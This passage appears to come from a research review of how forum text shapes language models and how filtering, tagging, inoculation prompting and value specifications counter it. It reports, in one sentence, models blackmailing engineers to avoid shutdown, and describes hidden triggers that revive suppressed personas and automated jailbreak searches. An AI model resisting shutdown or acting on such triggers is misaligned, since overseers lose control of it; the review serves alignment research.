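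The filters that Longpre and colleagues tested also score or delete whole documents. If a document is a long thread, one vicious comment may not raise its score enough for deletion. But a single listed word is enough to delete the entire thread, including any replies that told the offender to stop, which are some of the best evidence of what a community approves of.

Gehman and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minority identities, so filters probably delete too much text by and about minority groups. The model would then learn less about how these groups talk among themselves, and more of what it learned about them would come from other people's descriptions.

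### Adding 4chan to clean text

Longpre and colleagues judged their filters by how models behaved soon after pretraining. Most models now go through substantial further training before release, which affects whether filtering helps. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretraining on toxic text might make this later training easier.

In "When Bad Data Leads to Good Models", researchers pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's /pol/ board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

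The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. They also used supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and preference optimisation on a general set of rated answers. Finally, they tried steering, which involved finding directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic text from the rest, then pushing the activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. They did this in 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

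Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. One set came from ToxiGen, which has benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and the other from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
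| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model, though only by about two points with supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and preference optimisation worked best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test.

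Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, which these scores don't measure. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88), so it is fairer to compare treatments that do similar damage. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, about the same as strong steering gave the clean model. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is more convincing when it is weakly steered and the clean model gets medium steering. It then matched the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, scored much better on ToxiGen, and had a lower loss.

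### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model can suppress toxicity more cleanly if it has learned to represent it separately from other things. A model has to keep track of many more features than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. The researchers measure the worst overlap for a feature i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

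where each v is a vector of length one along a feature's direction. If E(i) is zero, pushing against feature i leaves all the others alone. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to that of something common and harmless, and pushing against one will disturb the other.

They first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, the average overlap can't be lower than

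√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)] = √[8 / (11 × 4)] = 0.43

In practice it was about 0.8 for most features. It was higher for features that were rare in the training data, and fell toward 0.8 as those features became more common.

The evidence from the Olmo models is more modest. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Adding 25% 4chan text raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but more heads became very accurate, and steering needs only the 30 most accurate. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model, compared with 6 in the clean model.

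A clearer representation could also help preference optimisation, but then it's odd that supervised fine-tuning gained so little.

### Would this work for a real model?

These models are tiny and were trained on about 25 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion for Olmo 3. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the best share of toxic text by experiment, and that 25% is too much. A large model's open-web training data may already contain enough abuse for the model to represent it well, in which case adding more would bring the drawbacks without the benefit.

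The comparison also lacks a control forum. The 4chan data added conversation as well as abuse, and some of the models' advantage could come from the conversation. Adding the same amount of text from a polite forum instead would separate the two effects.

Later training may be a bigger problem. Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can return a chat model to roughly the toxicity of its base model, and the 4chan model started eight points higher on ToxiGen than the clean one. Li and colleagues tested resistance to prompt attacks, not to further fine-tuning, using 200 harmful requests and a program that searches for prompts that get past a model's defences. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance.

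The study measured only toxicity, so a steered model might still express /pol/'s opinions in polite language. Removing the insults could even make those opinions harder to notice.

### Tags for toxicity and for source

Labels let a developer keep toxic text in the training data without teaching the model that such text is normal. The simplest label is a tag placed before each training document to mark it as toxic or harmless. When the model is used, the developer always supplies the harmless tag.

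Gehman and colleagues tested labelling by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on tagged documents. The chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless opening fell only from 48% to 44%, a much smaller drop than when they trained on non-toxic documents alone. Tags may work better if the model sees them throughout pretraining. Li and colleagues compared two versions of this with their own method. One added Perspective's score to each piece of text, and the other added a sentence calling the text toxic or non-toxic. With no further training, these reduced the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. The RealToxicityPrompts score fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

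A source tag identifies where a text came from, like the forum names heading the threads in the earlier example. It lets the model learn one forum's hostility without predicting more of it elsewhere. Unlike toxicity tags, source tags cover everything about the community, including opinions that members express politely.

CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from text with tags of this kind. Gehman and colleagues compared its output under a tag for Wikipedia with its output under a tag for general web text. When the model was given only a tag, its worst outputs were much less toxic under the Wikipedia tag. When it continued a harmless opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 44% under the Wikipedia tag and 50% under the web-text tag. After a toxic opening, the chances were 82% and 85%.

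A tag is only one clue among several, and the text that follows can outweigh it. A model trained on a forum's tagged logs may answer like a member when a user's message looks like a post from that forum, even though the tag is missing.

### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting, a newer kind of labelling, uses an instruction as the label. For example, before fine-tuning a model on rude replies, the developer adds a request for rudeness to each training prompt, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Two groups described the method at about the same time.

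Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated English prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

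Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The loss shows how this could work. If the model gives a hostile reply probability p, training on that reply pushes up the log-odds of hostility with a force proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.02 with a neutral prompt and 0.70 with an instruction to be rude, the push is proportional to 0.98 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Some of the remaining change will also depend on the instruction being present.

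If this is right, the more strongly an instruction brings out the trait before training, the better it should protect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) on several tasks, including one that used forum replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 24,000 replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1.

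Training with four of the five instructions tested led to less harassment than training normally and asking for a respectful reply afterwards. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response". Asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" didn't work, perhaps because the model had little information about what such a reply looks like. Across all the instructions, including neutral ones, those that produced more harassment before training tended to protect better against it when used in training (correlation 0.69).

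That is a problem with chat models, which may refuse to show the trait at all. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to give bad advice often failed to produce any. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one instruction, and the best was to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Part of the effect may come from training with any fixed prompt and then removing it, whether or not the prompt concerns the trait, according to an analysis cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). This can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" protected less well, and Tan and colleagues found the same for a decoy that closely resembled a working instruction.

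### Does the trait come back with the label?

Labelling the logs often keeps unwanted norms out, unless the prompt includes the label. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these rarely or never gave the name without the instruction, but they gave it nearly every time when the instruction was in the prompt.

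Similar wording also worked as a trigger. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but made others call themselves Hitler up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger this behaviour. Training with a different instruction left far fewer triggers, so the result depends a good deal on the wording.

In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and it behaved well under an ordinary prompt. They then added to its system prompt two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, the one about offending people who are politically correct and the one about matching a post's tone. The model then gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate, although the same lines had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. Nothing suggests that xAI had trained Grok in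 this way, but the test shows that a blunt system prompt can bring out behaviour that training had only hidden.

Labels may let through more unwanted behaviour when a model trains on human posts than when it trains on chatbot text. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for false answers. With that instruction in the prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Forum posts are probably even less like a chatbot's own writing than another model's answers are.

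*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more careful procedure. Developers add the instruction only to the examples that show the trait, and mix in clean examples whose prompts are neutral, unrelated or the opposite of the instruction. The model should then learn to show the trait only when given the instruction. Africa and Holmes tested this on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with harmful advice about sports, money and health. When a user typed the instruction or something close to it, 12% to 32% of answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned.

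### Labels that users can't type

Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a new token. They first taught the model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They used the token as the label during fine-tuning, then deleted it before release so nobody could type it. On the same tasks, typing the English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For Qwen on sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

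The method hides the trait without removing it, and putting the token back restored the trait. The same idea has been less successful earlier in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token in training documents before fine-tuning, and kept the ordinary word "quarantine" out of them. Africa and Holmes report that related cues could still bring the behaviour back, and that the token worked less well than a plain English instruction.

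The new token also failed on the task closest to a forum's norms. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models on toxic replies from r/ChangeMyView and measured harassment on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tried gradient routing, which stores what the model learns from the toxic examples in a separate set of weights and then deletes them:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
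| **Prompt doesn't ask for a mean reply** | | | |
| Trained without a label | 24.7 | 22.8 | 8.8 |
| Trained with the English label | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| Trained with the new token | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Trained with gradient routing | 3.8 | – | 4.5 |
| **Prompt asks for a mean reply** | | | |
| Before training | 59 | 13 | 65 |
| Trained without a label | 60.2 | 59.2 | 81.8 |
| Trained with the English label | 25.4 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
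| Trained with the new token | 50.0 | 54.2 | 40.6 |
| Trained with gradient routing | 4.4 | – | 4.8 |

(The dashes mark a model that failed the researchers' checks.)

Without a request for meanness, the English label reduced harassment only slightly in Qwen and Gemma. In OLMo, harassment more than doubled, and it isn't clear why. Labels therefore gave weak protection here, although they had worked for Wichers and colleagues on the same subreddit with a much smaller model.

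The lower half of the table is more encouraging. Models trained with the English label wrote milder replies when asked to be mean than models trained without it, and Wichers and colleagues found the same. This is probably because the label took on a new meaning in training. An untrained model told to be "very mean" may write a caricature, whereas a model trained on thousands of real replies under that instruction writes more like an irritable Reddit user. Training with the new token never uses the English words, so they gain no such meaning. That may be why the same request drew much harsher replies from those models (40.6 to 54.2) than from the ones trained with the English label (about 25).

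Gradient routing did far better than any label, but it can delete useful learning too. On sports advice, Africa and Holmes wanted their models to learn the harmless habit of including some historical background, which was in the same examples. Gemma included it in 13% of answers after gradient routing and in 89% with the new token. On r/ChangeMyView there was no similar useful learning to delete, because every version of the training made the models unpersuasive.

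All these methods require the developer to know what is unwanted and either describe it or pick out examples of it. This is easy enough for insults but much harder for a community's values, which a developer may not notice until the model has learned them. Labelling the logs with the forum's name might work better, since that would also cover norms nobody had thought to list. The model would probably still write like a member when a user mentioned the forum, which may be acceptable, but looser cues, such as a question about share prices, could have the same effect.

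## Can stated values and later training override what the logs taught?

Developers can also leave the logs as they are and train the model afterwards to follow a value specification, a written statement of how it should behave. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that this could take very little text. They picked eight sensitive subjects, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human appearance and behaviour was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. On politics, it should favour no party but oppose anything that undermines human rights, the law or democratic processes.

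They then wrote 80 training questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and ten on subjects the model had handled badly. A professional writer supplied the answers, and the researchers checked them against their positions. The answers were at most 340 words each, or 27,200 words in total. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these examples. As a control, they trained copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia.

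Each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three people, who didn't know which model had written an answer, rated how well it matched the position on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Subject | Untouched GPT-3 | After training on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
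| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |

The average gain was about one point. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the model had applied the positions beyond the questions it was trained on. Toxicity also fell, as the largest untouched model had the highest average Perspective score and the largest retrained model had the lowest, with the control models in between.

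The control has a weakness, because its passages weren't answers to questions. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 often rambled. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it described an old man at the end of a healthy and wealthy life. Some of the gain in ratings may therefore come from learning to answer questions calmly, regardless of the positions the answers took. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a better control that uses answers written to express the opposite values. Those answers would teach the same format, so any remaining difference would come from the values.

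They suspect that 80 examples were enough because GPT-3 had already been trained on plenty of web text with similar attitudes, which the new training drew on. By the same reasoning, they say, a developer could train a model to take nearly any position. If they are right, the method changes which part of its earlier training a model uses by default, but the rest remains and something else might bring it back.

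### Whose values did WildChat teach?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. They fine-tuned each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on WildChat, with about 256,000 English training examples, or on Alpaca, with about 47,000. An older OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions and answers from 175 examples written by people.

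Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern.

These shifts match the data. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. When the researchers looked more closely at 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations, they found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

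The neutrality probably came from the chatbot rather than its users, since the models learned to produce only ChatGPT's side of the conversations. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to GPT-3.5, which tended to decline such questions. Comparing the two datasets can't settle this, because they also differ in size and in what people ask. A better test would keep the users' prompts and replace the replies with those of a more opinionated model.

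Nobody seems to have chosen this norm for the new models. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the models learn the stances along with the answers.

### When preference data changes a model's values

The researchers next applied three kinds of preference optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. It then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method behind COMPO. SimPO learns from pairs of answers, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the model. Its loss for a pair is

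L = −ln σ((β/|y₊|) ln p(y₊ | x) − (β/|y₋|) ln p(y₋ | x) − γ)

where |y| is the length of an answer and γ is a margin. Once the preferred answer leads by more than the margin, the model gains little from widening the gap.

On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for action on climate change by 0.27, while DPO raised support for immigration by only 0.02. The SimPO results make Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion slightly too strong. They report minimal or no changes in values with two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

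Still, their explanation for the generally small effect is convincing. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers are neutral, training the model to prefer one over the other doesn't change how often it answers neutrally. For the same reason, training on a forum's votes should change a model's stances only if the higher-voted replies differ in stance from the lower-voted ones.

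To widen the gap, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in Llama 3 3B, averaged over the 11 topics:

| Method | WildChat model, trained to support | WildChat model, trained to oppose | Alpaca model, trained to support | Alpaca model, trained to oppose |
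|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Preference optimisation can evidently override what a model learned from WildChat. On abortion, DPO raised the WildChat model's support by 0.84 in one version and its opposition by 0.90 in the other.

Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already favours and only partly shifts it toward others. Their figures for the WildChat model don't fit this well, since opposition was the less familiar stance but rose slightly more on average. They also describe PPO as largely preserving earlier values, which is true of the WildChat model but not of the Alpaca model. (The published changes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical in every cell, so one set is presumably a copying error.)

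The differences between methods may be largely due to the training settings. The researchers used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, and a higher rate would change a model more with any of these methods. The experiment shows that clear contrasts in the data can change a model's values, but it is weak evidence about which method does this best.

### From a written document to a trained character

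AI companies now write specifications far longer than Solaiman and Dennison's eight positions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company was moving from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

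A document like this has to be turned into training examples before it can change a model's weights. One method is context distillation, in which a model answers questions with the specification in its prompt and then learns to give the same answers without it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on synthetic documents about their specification, then used context distillation, then rewarded the model for following the specification. Three of its five rules concerned harm, honesty and cheating on tests. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made learning easy to detect. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did.

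*SpecAlign* (2026) describes another method, which generates preference pairs from a company's specification, including cases close to the boundary of a rule. The preferred and rejected answers in these pairs differ in values, as they rarely did in UltraFeedback. Training on the pairs improved compliance across several models and specifications without making the models overcautious.

How much text a specification needs depends on the aim. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that a Gemma model improved only after more than about two million tokens, many times the length of the PALMS answers. But the PALMS answers were used to train GPT-3 to answer questions much like those in the test, whereas the later training was meant to make agents cautious in their decisions. The 2026 paper recommends writing constitutions that describe who the model is.

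Developers also disagree about whether to explain the rules. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Khursheed and colleagues summarise the result as showing that explaining the reasons behind rules can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it likewise said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

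Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from giving reasons for rules in their own experiment. They wrote three versions of their specification. One gave no reasons, one told the model to obey because the document assigned the rules, and one derived the other rules from American interests. Whichever version the model was trained on, it kept to the rules about equally well when later training rewarded breaking them. But the researchers trained one small model once on each version, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason for honesty, so better reasons might still help.

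### Is a system prompt enough?

A developer could put the specification in the system prompt instead of training the model on it. This takes little effort, is easy to undo, and sometimes works well. In the r/AmItheAsshole experiments, a list of the members' values brought the models' judgements much closer to the members'. However, a prompt, like retrieval, does not change the weights, so what the model learned from the logs can still conflict with the specification.

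*Alignment Pretraining* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text. One model's data also included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations. The models then went through identical later training, and in one test they also received the same system prompt asking for good behaviour. With that prompt, the model without the extra documents chose the harmful option in 34% of two-option scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with them. The shared prompt therefore did not cancel the effect of the different pretraining data. However, the study did not test forum logs, and the extra documents described the same scenarios as the questions.

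A prompt can also fail to undo training that contradicts it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for answering one kind of harmful request. Putting the specification back in the prompt afterwards did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

Further training can help a model keep its intended character even when earlier replies in the conversation don't show it. *Open Character Training* (2025) tested this by having the original model, without character training, write the first reply and a trained version write the second, after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then predicted the intended character from the second reply. Across three models, its F1 scores were between 0.66 and 0.84 when the models had trained only on example answers, and between 0.86 and 0.95 when they had also trained on text in which they reflected on their own character. The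 same training might help a chatbot stay civil after a hostile reply in its own history, but the test used only ordinary replies.

None of this work compares prompting with further training as ways to override norms a model has already taken on from a forum. Solaiman and Dennison asked in 2021 whether putting their examples in the prompt could match fine-tuning, but all 80 wouldn't fit in GPT-3's prompt. They would fit in a current model's prompt, so the comparison would now be easy. Researchers could train a model on r/wallstreetbets, put the 80 examples in one copy's prompt, fine-tune a second copy on them, and test both copies on hostile and ordinary requests.

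### How a few later examples can undo a specification

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. Under the written Charter, each voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest assignments that year. The Charter also has rules for breaking ties, but none about price. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the Charter. After some general instruction-following training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest.

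When the Charter and cost later favoured different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the Charter, and the model followed the Charter 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% when 2% of its fine-tuning examples favoured the Charter.

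This is less strange than the 2% figure makes it look, because the other 98% of the examples fitted either motive equally well. Only the 164 could teach the model one motive rather than the other. Even so, a few examples of what to do had more effect than a huge number of documents about it.

If a model picked up its norms from a long forum log, a small set of clear examples may be enough to change its default behaviour, as the PALMS results also suggest. But the next dataset could reverse the change with just as little data, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on customer chats may not notice that 2% of them contradict the specification.

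A conversation with the model may not reveal the reversal either. In chat, the model that no longer followed the Charter still described its rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. In a related experiment, the researchers used rewards instead of fine-tuning examples, and a Gemma model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. This resembles the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and is a good reason to test what a model does after each round of training.

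Rules also carried over poorly without examples. In another version, the fine-tuning examples all favoured the Charter over profit but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on the Charter documents, and 19% if it had been trained on unrelated ones. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

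### Does the override remove the old tendency or mask it?

Most of the evidence suggests that later training masks what a model learned earlier rather than removing it. Khursheed and colleagues found that training models on a specification delayed the effect of rewards that contradicted it. After 60 steps of training with those rewards, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of the relevant requests, compared with 82% for a version without the specification, but after 120 steps the rates were nearly the same. The models retained the rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included the claim that the rules didn't cover the case, compared with 34% for the other version.

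Parts of the trained character survived outside the behaviour that the rewards targeted. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models still cheated on short writing tasks only about half as often as the comparison model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, while the preference for America often faded.

The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this pattern. The difference between the models persisted after further training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The researchers point out that this later training dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests, while the documents concerned deception and power-seeking. Later training seems to change the behaviour it covers and leave much of the rest unchanged. Training a forum's insults out of a model may therefore leave the forum's opinions in place.

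Training a model on bad text early on doesn't always make the finished model worse. The same researchers trained another model on extra documents about AI systems that misbehaved. Before later training, it chose the harmful option more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but afterwards it chose that option less often than the ordinary model. This resembles the finding that later treatment works better on models trained on some 4chan text, and the researchers offer the same explanation. They also found ways of adding such documents that did make the finished model worse, so the result depends on how and when the documents are added.

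Apart from masking, later training can fail because the earlier text has damaged the model. In the "brain rot" study, no amount of further training the researchers tried fully repaired the damage.

To test this directly, researchers could train one model on a forum's log and a matched model on another forum's, then train both on the same value specification, and finally fine-tune both on a harmless instruction dataset such as Dolly. If only the first model drifted back toward the first forum's tone and stances, the specification had masked them. Researchers could also measure how quickly a model relearns the behaviour. If the retrained model becomes abusive again after 100 posts, while a fresh copy takes 10,000, the retrained model has kept much of what it learned.

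The final stage matters because hardly any model stays as its developer left it. Hawkins and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring toxicity back, and that the effects are hard to predict. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model and 92 of one Gemma model with their originals. The fine-tuned versions were riskier on average in many categories, but both families became safer on copyright, a difference that an average over all categories would hide.

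Even carefully checked training examples can lead a model to misbehave if it is used in a different setting from the one they came from. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were acceptable in their own context, then tested the models where the same behaviour would be wrong. Unacceptable answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. Forum logs contain many examples of this kind. A blunt verdict on a stranger's marriage is welcome on r/AmItheAsshole and would pass a review against that forum's rules, but a bank's customers would not want one from its help desk.

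### Who chooses the stated values?

Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on American law and international human rights law, and they acknowledge that this reflects a single cultural point of view. One position opposes using non-conventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as an alternative to medical treatment. A model trained on a herbalists' forum and then on these positions would lose a norm that many members care about. Most people would want a general assistant to follow the position on medicine when somebody asks how to treat cancer, but herbalists who wanted a tool for discussing their own tradition might reasonably object.

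Solaiman and Dennison think a community's members should have a say in stances that affect them. They add that choosing one position for a large group can marginalize its minorities. Getting thousands of people to agree on what the answers should express is harder than writing 80 of them.

At present, the companies that train the largest models mostly decide which values those models are trained to follow. *Claude's Constitution* lists Anthropic staff as its authors and also credits several Claude models and many other contributors. It covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic has also given up its copyright in the text, so a community may copy and rewrite it. To train a model on the new version, however, the community needs weights it can change, which in practice means an open model or a company willing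 to do the work.

The rules that many forums post, such as r/askscience's ban on jokes, are the beginnings of a specification. Training on these rules would teach a model what the community approves of, which raw logs convey poorly. The Charter experiment suggests that every rule would need examples. Moderators could take these examples from comments they have removed.

Training on votes, as COMPO did, lets community members shape a model without writing rules. But they can't argue about a preference that exists only as a set of numbers, whereas a minority can object to a written rule before training starts.

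A developer could avoid some conflicts between a company's values and a forum's norms by training the company's values as the default and keeping the forum's norms for prompts that name the forum. The model would then need to keep the two apart, which labels only partly achieve. If the members enjoy insults that the company forbids, whoever controls the weights will decide whether the model produces them.
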